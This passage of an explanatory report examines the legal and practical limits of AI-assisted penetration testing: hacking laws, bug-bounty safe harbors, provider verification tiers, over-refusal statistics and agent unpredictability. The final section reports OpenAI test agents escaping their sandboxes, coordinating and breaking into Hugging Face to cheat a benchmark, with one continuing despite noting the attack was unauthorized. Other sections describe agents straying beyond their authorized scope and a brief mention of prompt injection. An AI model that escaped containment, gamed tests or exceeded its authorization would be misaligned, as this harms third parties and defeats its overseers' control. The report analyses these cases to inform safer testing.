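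Neither concession clearly covers reading the clinic's letters. The department's example of conduct that prosecutors should still pursue is a person with access to one email account who knowingly reads other users' emails. Reading other patients' letters is much the same, so the curious patient's protection would depend on whether prosecutors accepted that she was doing research. The requirement that access be "solely" for research is hard to meet for somebody who began out of curiosity, and perhaps also for a company that hopes a break-in will bring it customers.

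The policy leaves several risks in place. It guides prosecutors but does not change the law. *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (Krebs on Security, 2022) reports that legal experts warn a defendant cannot use the policy as a defense in court.

The Justice Department's policy doesn't stop anyone from suing. Ahn and Contarino (2022), in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*, noted within a week of the announcement that researchers might still face civil liability. The CFAA lets a victim sue over a violation that caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and those losses can include the cost of investigating. A clinic that hired consultants to find out what a stranger had read could easily spend that much. A smaller loss would also be enough if the intrusion might have impaired a patient's care. In September 2026, OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over attacks by its AI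 agents, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

The Justice Department's policy on hacking cases doesn't bind state prosecutors. California, for instance, has its own computer crime statute. The two testers arrested at an Iowa courthouse faced state burglary charges, which a federal hacking policy could not have prevented.

A later administration could also withdraw the policy. The 2022 version replaced one from 2014 and took effect the day the department announced it, and so could a successor. Because the general time limit for federal charges is five years, new prosecutors could charge a researcher for work their predecessors would have ignored. The department had not withdrawn the policy by October 2026, when Johnson still quoted its charging standard as current.

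### Britain, Belgium and Portugal

British law is stricter. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offense to make a computer perform any function with intent to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Prosecutors don't have to prove damage, theft or even a successful break-in, and the maximum sentence is two years. Access is authorized if someone entitled to control it has consented, so the clinic's signature protects the tester on systems the clinic controls. The Act has no defense for good-faith research. The patient who tries another number to check whether the flaw is real has probably already committed the offense, because she knows the letter she is requesting isn't hers.

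Security companies have campaigned for years for a statutory defense, which would let a researcher argue good faith in court. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, said that the government was looking at creating one for people who find and report vulnerabilities and respect certain safeguards. His statement does not itself provide a defense, so anyone planning unsolicited research in Britain should check whether Parliament has passed one and whether it is in force. Without one in force, good motives can affect only the decision to prosecute and the sentence after a conviction.

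Belgium has protected researchers by law since 2023. They may look for vulnerabilities in a Belgian organization's systems without its permission if they don't intend to defraud or harm anyone and do only what is needed to verify the flaw. They must send the organization and the national cybersecurity center a short notification within 24 hours of discovery and a full one within 72 hours, and they may not publish without the center's agreement. Portugal added an exemption for researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. They must report at once, take no financial benefit beyond normal professional pay, and delete any data within ten days of the fix. They may not use phishing or attacks that overload a system.

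Unlike the American policy, such a law gives the researcher an argument that a judge has to consider. In exchange, she accepts stricter conditions, some of which AI may make harder to meet. An agent can produce hundreds of suspected flaws overnight, most of them false. If the 24 hours begin when the agent records a suspected flaw, a small team could miss the deadline before anyone has read the list. If they begin when a person confirms the flaw, a slow reader gets more time than a fast one. A careful researcher in Belgium would run her agent only as fast as she can check its results.

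A national exemption also protects testers only under that country's law. If the clinic is in Antwerp and its hosting provider is in Virginia, a test can reach machines covered by Belgian law and machines covered by American law, and the Belgian exemption would not bind an American prosecutor.

### Reading a safe harbor

Outside those countries, most researchers without a contract rely on safe harbors, which companies write into the rules of their bug bounty programs. disclose.io's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* defines a safe harbor as wording in a company's policy that protects people from legal action over the flaws they report, provided they acted in good faith "as the recipient defines it". Companies define good faith differently, so the protection varies between them.

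HackerOne runs bounty programs for other companies, and new programs include its *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* by default. The statement's definition of good-faith research is almost word for word the Justice Department's.

The most valuable clause declares such research to be "authorized activity". Hacking laws punish unauthorized access, so an owner who authorizes the access removes part of the crime. A promise not to sue is weaker because it binds only the company, and a prosecutor could still treat the access as unauthorized. GitHub, which hosts software projects, names the CFAA and treats research within its rules as authorized under that law, and its *Rules of Engagement* adds California's Penal Code.

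The company also waives any terms of service that conflict with the research. Many websites forbid users to probe them, so without this waiver a researcher could follow the bounty rules and still break the contract she accepted when she opened an account.

The protection applies only if the program is active and the researcher makes "a good faith effort to comply" with its guidelines. The word "effort" leaves room for honest mistakes, but HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* makes clear that systems outside the program's scope remain off limits. Some companies also exclude certain methods. IBM does not authorize phishing, physical entry, tests that impair a system, or any testing that compromises or exfiltrates data.

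If the researcher meets the conditions, the company promises not to take legal action against her or report her. The promise also covers bypassing technical protections, which American copyright law separately restricts. If someone else takes her to court, the company promises to make it known that she acted in good faith. It does not promise to pay her legal fees, but in the United States a nonprofit called the Security Research Legal Defense Fund helps with those.

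Finally, the company cannot authorize research on a third party's infrastructure, and its statement does not bind third parties. Most companies now run on other companies' software, so this exclusion can leave much of what an attacker would see outside the authorized scope.

The statement leaves open who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises that the company should not decide alone, that both sides should look to common practice if they disagree, and that nobody should withdraw the protection afterward. Anthropic, by contrast, reserves "final and sole discretion" over the question in its bounty rules of May 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* criticized Anthropic and Meta for this wording because it could deter honest researchers. The criticism is fair. A company has reasons to want the last word, since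 an extortionist will also claim good faith, but a researcher needs to know whether she is protected before the company reads a report that may embarrass it.

### Testing AI is different from testing with AI

In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a second statement, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects people who examine an AI system that the adopting company owns or controls, for example by trying to make a chatbot produce dangerous output. It doesn't cover using an AI agent to examine a booking site, though the clinic's tester could easily assume from the name that it does.

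HackerOne had a good reason to write its framework. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) that the Justice Department's language does not necessarily apply to all AI research. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense, so a promise about "security research" might not protect her.

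The tester would need the older Gold Standard statement, which doesn't mention automation. That omission probably helps her, since a definition based on purpose and care can cover an AI agent as well as a person typing. Program rules can still restrict automated testing. Anthropic's rules, for example, forbid tools that generate substantial traffic and let the company close unproven reports written by AI.

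If the booking site had a chatbot that answered patients' questions, she might need both statements, one for the chatbot and one for the rest of the site. The company behind her agent's model also has its own terms of use, which neither statement waives.

### One flaw under three kinds of permission

Suppose the clinic has hired the tester and signed a scope that includes the booking site. The clinic can authorize work on its office network and its own patients' records, but not an attack on software that another company runs on a host's machines. So before March she gets written consent from the software company and checks the host's published rules on testing. Her agent finds the letter flaw, and she opens two letters, stops and reports it. If someone calls the police, she can show them the signed scope, the software company's consent and the host's rules. Without the software company's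 consent, she could face a claim from that company even if the clinic was satisfied with her work.

In another version, nobody has hired her, but the software company runs a public bounty program with HackerOne's statement and rules like Anthropic's. Those rules forbid attacks that compromise any account other than the researcher's own, so she registers two invented patients on the company's demonstration site and uses one account to open the other patient's letter. This proves the flaw without exposing anybody, and the company has authorized it. She still may not try it on the clinic's live site, because the clinic never joined the program and the letters there belong to real patients. In the earlier version, the clinic's signature covered its data but not the company's software.

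Without permission, she is in the same position as the patient who changed the number in her browser. American federal prosecutors would probably leave her alone if she stopped at one letter and reported it, but the clinic could sue and a state prosecutor could charge her. In Britain she would have no good-faith defense unless Parliament had created one. In Belgium the law would protect her if she went no further than verifying the flaw and notified the right people within a day.

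Using an AI agent would make her position much worse. If she gave it her password and asked whether the site was safe, it might request every letter in the database without her watching. Requesting one letter looks like verification, but requesting four thousand looks like theft, and neither the Belgian rule nor the American policy is likely to protect someone whose tool collected them all. She would struggle to persuade anyone that the collection was designed to avoid harm.

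### Cathedral and Anthropic

The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic, which became public on October 26, 2026, shows how far a public program's permission extends when an agent follows a path into other companies' software.

Cathedral says its agents accessed as little data as possible, and its draft report presents the weaknesses as a warning to every American company. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a business with military ambitions and a valuation of $1.4 billion. Cathedral therefore had something to gain from a famous target, but that doesn't prove bad faith, since every bug bounty hunter also hopes to gain something.

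Anthropic confirmed that the agents reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It denied that they reached users' conversations, source code or model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes a representative who said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The company also complained of incomplete disclosure and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security.

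Press accounts differ on which program this was. Yildirim describes the one that pays rewards, while Chowdhary calls it a vulnerability disclosure program, which need not pay anything. The difference hardly matters for the main question, because Anthropic's bounty rules and its general disclosure policy, as Johnson quotes it, both limit researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw.

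Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026, which may have changed before October, authorize testing of "Anthropic's systems". That may or may not include a vendor's human resources software that holds Anthropic's data. The rules offer $100 for flaws that third parties fix through Anthropic, so the company evidently expects some reports about other firms' products. But Anthropic cannot give permission on a vendor's behalf. The vendors, whom neither side has publicly named, could object to the intrusion even if Anthropic welcomed it.

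Cathedral has the most difficulty meeting the rules on data. Researchers must avoid accessing the content of any communications on Anthropic's systems "unless such access is inadvertent", and may not download or keep what they collect. Cathedral's draft report lists salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. A person or an agent would have to read the messages to know what they were about. Cathedral could answer that its agents came across them by accident and that it kept nothing. That would be a good answer if the logs supported it, but accessing only "the absolute minimum" is not the same as accessing it inadvertently, because even minimal access can be deliberate.

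Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure is harder to assess. Its rules require researchers to report any data they access by accident, but do not explicitly require a record of every failed attempt. Cathedral broke the rules if it left out some of the data it had seen, but the breach is much less clear if it left out only the days it spent failing to get in through Anthropic's own software. The rules also forbid telling outsiders about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing, and neither Yildirim nor Chowdhary reports whether Anthropic had done so before The Washington Post reviewed the draft.

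Cathedral had sound permission to probe Anthropic's own systems, but its permission for what its agents read inside a vendor's systems was doubtful. A neutral referee with the logs could probably settle the matter quickly, but the published rules don't provide for one. Anthropic decides whether the researcher who embarrassed it acted in good faith, and if it decides she didn't, its promise not to sue no longer applies.

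### What a permission for AI-driven testing should add

If an AI agent will do the testing, the clinic and its tester should agree in writing on several points that an ordinary scope leaves out.

They should specify which model and harness she will use, how many agents may run at once, how many requests they may send per minute, and which actions need human approval. She should ask before switching to a newer model mid-test, since the switch could make her harness much stronger. Anthropic also makes bounty hunters attach their username to each request, and the clinic could copy this rule so its staff can tell her agent from an attacker's.

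The permission should list every outside company whose machines or accounts the agent may touch, with that company's consent attached. All other third-party services should be off limits by default. The permission should also state that if the agent finds a way into a supplier's systems, it should report the finding and is not authorized to enter. Such a sentence in Anthropic's rules might have prevented much of the argument in October.

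The permission also has to cover data sent to the model provider. If the tester uses a closed model, her agent sends the provider the text of each letter it opens. That could breach a contract that forbids exfiltration, as IBM's rules do, even if she never saves a copy. The clinic can require a model that runs on her own hardware, or invented patients in place of real ones. Otherwise it should approve a named provider and settle how long that provider may keep the text. Health privacy law may remove some of these choices, so the clinic's lawyer should review this clause before it goes to the tester.

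Both sides need a way to stop the test. The permission should give two telephone numbers that someone will answer at night, and let the clinic halt the test at any time without giving a reason. The tester should promise to shut down every agent within a fixed number of minutes, including any that her agents have started. The clinic should also be able to stop the test without her, by disabling the accounts it created for the test. They should try all of this on the first evening, while the agent is still doing something harmless.

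## Getting access to a capable model

Once the clinic has signed the scope, its tester asks a closed model to write the script that requests letters by number. A thief who wanted the same script would type much the same request. The company behind the model sees the request and whatever it knows about the account. It doesn't see the clinic's signature, and if the tester pastes the contract into the prompt, the company has no quick way to tell whether it's forged.

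### Two kinds of mistake

The provider has to guess a user's intent, and it can mistakenly refuse a legitimate tester or help an attacker. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 guide from the AI security company Irregular, treats some mistakes of both kinds as unavoidable. A question about exploiting a memory error could come from a researcher or from a state-backed hacking group. Someone with bad intentions can lie about having permission, as the Cairn attackers did, or split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent.

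Defenders and attackers use the same words, so vocabulary doesn't help much in telling them apart. Models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to refuse more often when a prompt contains a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and explaining that the work is defensive can make a refusal even more likely.

Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for security help in one week, and 1,000 of them are criminals. The provider's filter judges 95% of each group correctly. It blocks 950 criminals and lets 50 through, but it also blocks 4,950 of the 99,000 honest users, who make up 84% of the 5,900 people blocked. A stricter filter that caught 99% of criminals but wrongly blocked 20% of honest users would let only 10 criminals through, but it would block 19,800 honest users.

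Agents make this worse for honest users, because an agent sends many requests. If the 5% error applied separately to each request, a tester whose agent sent 200 would get about ten refusals. A criminal who kept rewording his request would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 tries. In practice the errors are not independent, since a filter that blocks one request will probably block a similar one. A provider can also learn more from an account's history than from any single request, and could treat 13 failed attempts in a row as a warning sign.

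How strict a model should be also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A refused tester may lose an hour of work or a client. A criminal who gets an answer may break into a hundred companies, or he may learn only what he could have found with a search engine. Irregular therefore suggests sorting requests by difficulty. Anyone can look up basic techniques, so refusing to explain them prevents little harm. Few people need expert techniques, and most of them work for known organizations that can prove who they are. Irregular also suggests considering how long a flaw has been public, for example by refusing to write an exploit for one published yesterday but helping with an old one that most owners have patched.

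### Sorting requests and people

Besides simply answering or refusing, a provider can answer and monitor the account, answer only after checking the user's identity, or refuse and keep monitoring. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules, but the company may warn, slow down or remove an account it suspects of breaking them.

Anthropic divides the requests it blocks into two categories, according to Cycode, a security company that joined its program for verified users. Work with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, is blocked for everyone. Dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, is blocked by default, but approved users can have the block adjusted. Public models have the strict settings, which "block most cyber work" according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*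 (2026), though users can still have code reviewed or known flaws patched without joining the program.

A model may refuse a request because of its training, or a separate filter may block the request before or after the model handles it. Removing the filter may therefore change very little. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as ones for chains of exploits or ways around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with the filter and 2.0% for approved users without it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

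These figures don't measure the rate of wrongful refusals, because OpenAI chose requests that would be dangerous to fulfil for a malicious user. One sample prompt is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored passwords and decrypts browser cookies, with no mention of who owns the Mac. The security model answered it. At that level of access, OpenAI relies on having checked the user in advance, since the request itself gives no reason to trust them.

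Such checks help because they give the provider good reason to loosen the filter for users who pass. In the invented example, suppose 10,000 users pass an identity check, and only 20 of them are criminals with false papers or stolen accounts. The same 95% filter would now block 499 honest users to stop 19 criminals, about 26 for each criminal, compared with five before. But the criminals who remain would also get the looser filter, so a verified account becomes worth stealing. Criminals already steal access to models, which helps explain why the programs require honest customers to use strong login protection.

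### The current terms

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and Daybreak, the equivalent program at OpenAI, both sort approved users into tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity check; target of two days for a decision |
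| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Up to 75 users; background checks; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
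| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized testing and vulnerability research | Separate approval for the strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber |

At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users still get refusals at both companies, and Anthropic admits that its filters block some permitted work.

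These terms don't suit the clinic's tester well. As an individual, she can get only Anthropic's Defense Access, which would let her confirm a suspected flaw but is not the tier for penetration tests. The clinic can't apply for her, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. If she runs a registered firm, she can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalog of vulnerabilities, or with a recognized testing accreditation. Without either, a small firm needs at least two certified testers, a registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work, so a one-person firm would not qualify.

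Anthropic also treats client work as external use, which needs a second approval after the first. It aims to make the two decisions in a total of three weeks, but warns that the longer one may be delayed. So she would have to apply well over a month before a test in March.

Daybreak has a similar gap. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI's August announcement described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Blue would not be enough for testing the clinic's booking site, which is a production system, meaning one in live use. OpenAI gave penetration tests of such systems as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol still refused with its filter off. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less only for users with Red access.

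OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but forbids them from giving their customers access. This seems to mean that a firm with Red access could test the clinic's site and hand over a report, but could not give the clinic's manager a login. OpenAI also says the program is for internal use only, so a consultant should get OpenAI to confirm this interpretation in writing.

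Testing beyond the scope the clinic authorized can also count as cyber abuse under OpenAI's definition, which includes dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization". Under the program's terms for business customers, a customer whose use breaks those terms must cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties as a result, without the usual cap on the customer's liability. A tester whose agent strayed onto another clinic's records could owe money to OpenAI as well as to that clinic.

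### Project Glasswing

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted tiered access, but they started differently. In April 2026, OpenAI was opening its security models to a broad group of verified people and firms, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organizations to Claude Mythos Preview, by the count in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through a plan it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model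 had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic expected other models to catch up soon. The company argued that giving defenders the model first would let them fix those flaws before attackers had anything similar.

This is structured access, in which chosen users work with a capability through a controlled service without getting a copy. The provider keeps the control it would lose by publishing the model's weights, but only if it can keep unauthorized users out. On the day of the announcement, members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

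Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organizations, for a total of 120. The White House objected, fearing misuse and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all without slowing down the government's own work. The National Security Agency was already using the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, an AI adviser, among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The government was therefore judging who else should have the model while competing with them for it, and its concern about computing power applied however trustworthy a hospital or a water company might be.

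In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing after discussions that included the US government, bringing the total to roughly 200, well above the number the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes members in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic did not name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

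On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including members. Some government organizations could get Mythos 5 back from June 26, and the controls ended on June 30, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. His worst fear did not come true, because the models came back within three weeks, but a hospital under attack in mid-June could not have waited that long.

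In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its verification program and moved the existing members to Specialized Access. Mythos models are now available in all three tiers, so an approved freelancer can use one for defensive work.

### What refusals cost defenders

By July 2026 professional researchers were complaining publicly. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of reporting by TechCrunch, describes their case in detail. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The faulty code may be unreachable in practice or matter only in a rare configuration. A filter that allows the search for flaws but blocks exploits therefore leaves a tester with a list of suspected flaws. At the clinic, the tester would know that letters have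 numbers but not whether the site would release the letters.

Researchers also complained that the same request could get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal after that, even for approved users. An employee of a smartphone component maker that was outside the verified programs found that the model stopped as soon as it recognized a security task.

Other researchers had less trouble. Some used AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write helper tools, and looked for bugs themselves. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Claude Code and getting approval a few days after he applied. Staff at Crowdfense, a company that buys undisclosed exploits, kept bug hunting on local models because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and they didn't want to send it to anyone, so fewer refusals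 would not have moved that work back to a closed model.

These accounts come from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show how often models refuse authorized work. To measure that, researchers could take requests from work known to be authorized, send them repeatedly to each model and count the refusals by type of task. Providers could do this with their approved customers' traffic. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recommends that security teams track refusals locally and use the record to decide how much to depend on outside models.

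The clearest case is that of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with their safety filters off broke into Hugging Face's network. When Hugging Face's staff investigated, a closed model refused to help, so they used an open-weight one instead. *The Guardrails Catch The Wrong Hands* objects that only the defenders were restricted. The closed model probably refused because incident responders have to show a model the intruder's commands and code, which a filter can mistake for preparation for an attack.

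In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It does so only for companies that applied in advance. Even Anthropic's two-day target is too slow for someone who has just discovered an intruder, so a security team should apply before it has an incident and keep an open-weight model ready in case the closed model still refuses.

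WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from a technology services company, argues more broadly that blanket refusals stop few determined attackers while reliably obstructing defenders. The claim about defenders is well supported, but the claim about attackers is too strong, because criminals have plainly wanted closed models. The novice in Addis Ababa used Claude Code and Codex for his 14 break-ins. His case counts against the filters he got past, but it also suggests that better filters would hinder a beginner if they pushed him toward a weaker model. Nobody can count the beginners who gave up after a refusal. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained that the restrictions were driving law-abiding specialists to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. The attackers who used GLM through Cairn had made the same move, so the filters no longer separate attackers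 from defenders among people who use these models.

### Ten state AI bills

Providers may soon have legal reasons to be strict too. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reviewed ten bills from seven US states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers of advanced models to take measures such as publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None creates an offense or liability for security researchers, but none has a safe harbor for authorized research that uses AI.

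The definitions vary in how much ordinary security testing they could cover. A Michigan bill lists a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks a developer must plan for, and does not distinguish hired testers from criminals. California's law and several similar measures cover a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes testing in which a person directs each step, but may include testing by an agent left to run unattended overnight.

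Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond it, that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized test, such as the one the clinic signed for, is therefore not a cyberattack, however much of it an agent carries out. The other definitions don't depend on authorization. A thief who copied four thousand letters and changed nothing might also fall outside Connecticut's definition, because he would have harmed only their confidentiality.

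Connecticut's law excludes authorized testing from the risks a developer must plan for, but even that law doesn't require the developer to give authorized testers access to its model. A safe harbor of the kind disclose.io wants would forbid the developer to treat their tests as misuse.

disclose.io says it is inferring that the bills will make models refuse more. The thresholds are more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any penetration test would cause. But a developer must act before the damage occurs, so it restricts the capability that might cause it, and a tester's ambiguous request uses the same capability. A documented duty to reduce the risk gives the developer one more reason to refuse that request.

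This is plausible, but the providers refused such requests before any of the bills existed, and they have since built programs to restore testers' access. Comparing refusal rates before and after a law takes effect would not settle the question, because the companies keep replacing their models. Adding Connecticut's wording to the other bills would still be a sensible precaution, since it would protect authorized work without weakening any duty concerning real attacks.

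### Who gets to decide

The verified-access programs let a few companies decide who may use the best tools to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Some of the first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so early access gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. Testers outside the United States also have to worry about relying on foreign models. Happe and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, in which American companies accounted for over 52% of use in May 2026 and Chinese companies for over 35%. A tester in Antwerp therefore depends on decisions made in two countries where she cannot vote, and the June shutdown is one example of how such decisions can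 affect her.

Anthropic had a sound basis for how it chose Glasswing members. It estimated that, for most of the members that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so fixing their code first protected the most people per user admitted. By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The clinic's patients benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes its software, but not when the flaw is in a booking program used by several hundred clinics, because choosing members by size would never cover it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing's 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those.

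The companies have offered ways to benefit without joining the top tiers. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product, Claude Security, and started a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* promotes using vetted security firms, which run the models for their clients. These offers spread the benefit much more widely than access to the models. But the clinic still has to buy its defense from a firm that OpenAI or Anthropic has chosen, and the free scans don't cover the booking software, which isn't open source.

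Structured access is still the better choice for a model that is well ahead of what attackers can download. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Releasing an unfiltered version to everyone at the same time would give attackers a working tool immediately, while defenders would still need weeks to write and install patches. This argument weakens as rivals catch up, which can happen quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Happe and colleagues consider comparable in capability.

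The way the companies control access is more unfair than the fact that they control it. Both reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion. A tester whom Anthropic rejects may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic reviews that application too. An outside body could hear appeals and publish how many applicants each company turns down, by country and size of firm. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organization could host large security projects, and such an organization would be well suited to reviewing access decisions. A one-person firm with a clean record and a signed scope should also be able to qualify without hiring a second tester.

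The clinic may have to choose a model on privacy grounds before it considers fairness. Anthropic requires most members of its program to let it retain data, and OpenAI doesn't exempt approved users from retention by default. The clinic's manager doesn't want patients' letters on another company's computers, so the tester uses a public closed model to review her harness's code and runs an open-weight model on her own machine to test the live site. She accepts that the open-weight model may miss flaws a stronger one would find. It is also less likely to refuse her requests, and no provider monitors her use of it, so only her harness and her own attention will keep the agent out of the other clinics' records.

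## Keeping an agent within scope and answering for what it does

The clinic's tester now has a signed scope and a model that runs on her own machine. She still has to keep an agent inside one clinic's part of a website that several hundred clinics share. The agent works overnight, and she can't watch each step. If it goes outside that clinic's part of the site, a person has to answer for it.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

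Happe and colleagues argue that, without the older tools' limits, agents are unpredictable in their behavior, impact and users. A model given the same goal twice may take different steps, and the explanation it produces afterward may be invented. Nobody can list in advance what an agent will affect, because it has a general goal and a wide choice of tools. Outsiders can also steer it through prompt injection, for example by putting text on a web page that the model treats as an instruction from its user. The users are unpredictable because someone can now attack a network by typing a goal in ordinary language, without the years of training this used to take, during which people picked up the profession's ethics.

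Older tools had some of these properties separately. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unexpected input to make it fail, makes unpredictable discoveries, but specialists run it and it produces only a list of findings. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, let people launch attacks they could not have written, but the collection was fixed and the user chose the target. Happe and colleagues think that in each case the remaining limits made up for the missing one. They know of no earlier offensive tool that lacked all three limits.

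Computer worms are a closer precedent for AI agents than fuzzers or Metasploit. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of them. In 2001 a young Dutchman who knew little about programming made the Anna Kournikova worm with a free kit that anyone could use, and it spread around the world by email. Nobody could predict how far a worm made with the kit would spread. But an analyst who had read the worm's code knew what every copy would do, which is not true of an agent, so the claim that agents are new still holds.

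A hired human hacker resembles an AI agent more closely than any tool does. The hacker is unpredictable, can attack almost anything and may work for anyone who pays. But the police can arrest a hacker, and people dispute liability for agents largely because there is no equivalent person to arrest.

The argument applies best to a tool that anyone can download. In a single authorized test, the tester decides who uses the agent and can limit what it reaches, so only its behavior is unpredictable, much as with a fuzzer. This depends on the limits holding, and in 2026 such limits failed at several companies with far more staff and money than the tester has.

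### Agents that attacked outsiders

The largest known case happened at OpenAI in the early summer of 2026, while the company was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test environments were meant to keep most agents off the internet and apart from one another, but an investigation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to a legal complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The agents took over parts of OpenAI's research network, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

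OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, because they were trying to cheat on a test by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they kept attacking because they had read that the grading program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, and the intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores.

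Some agents wrote in their working notes that the attack was unauthorized, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

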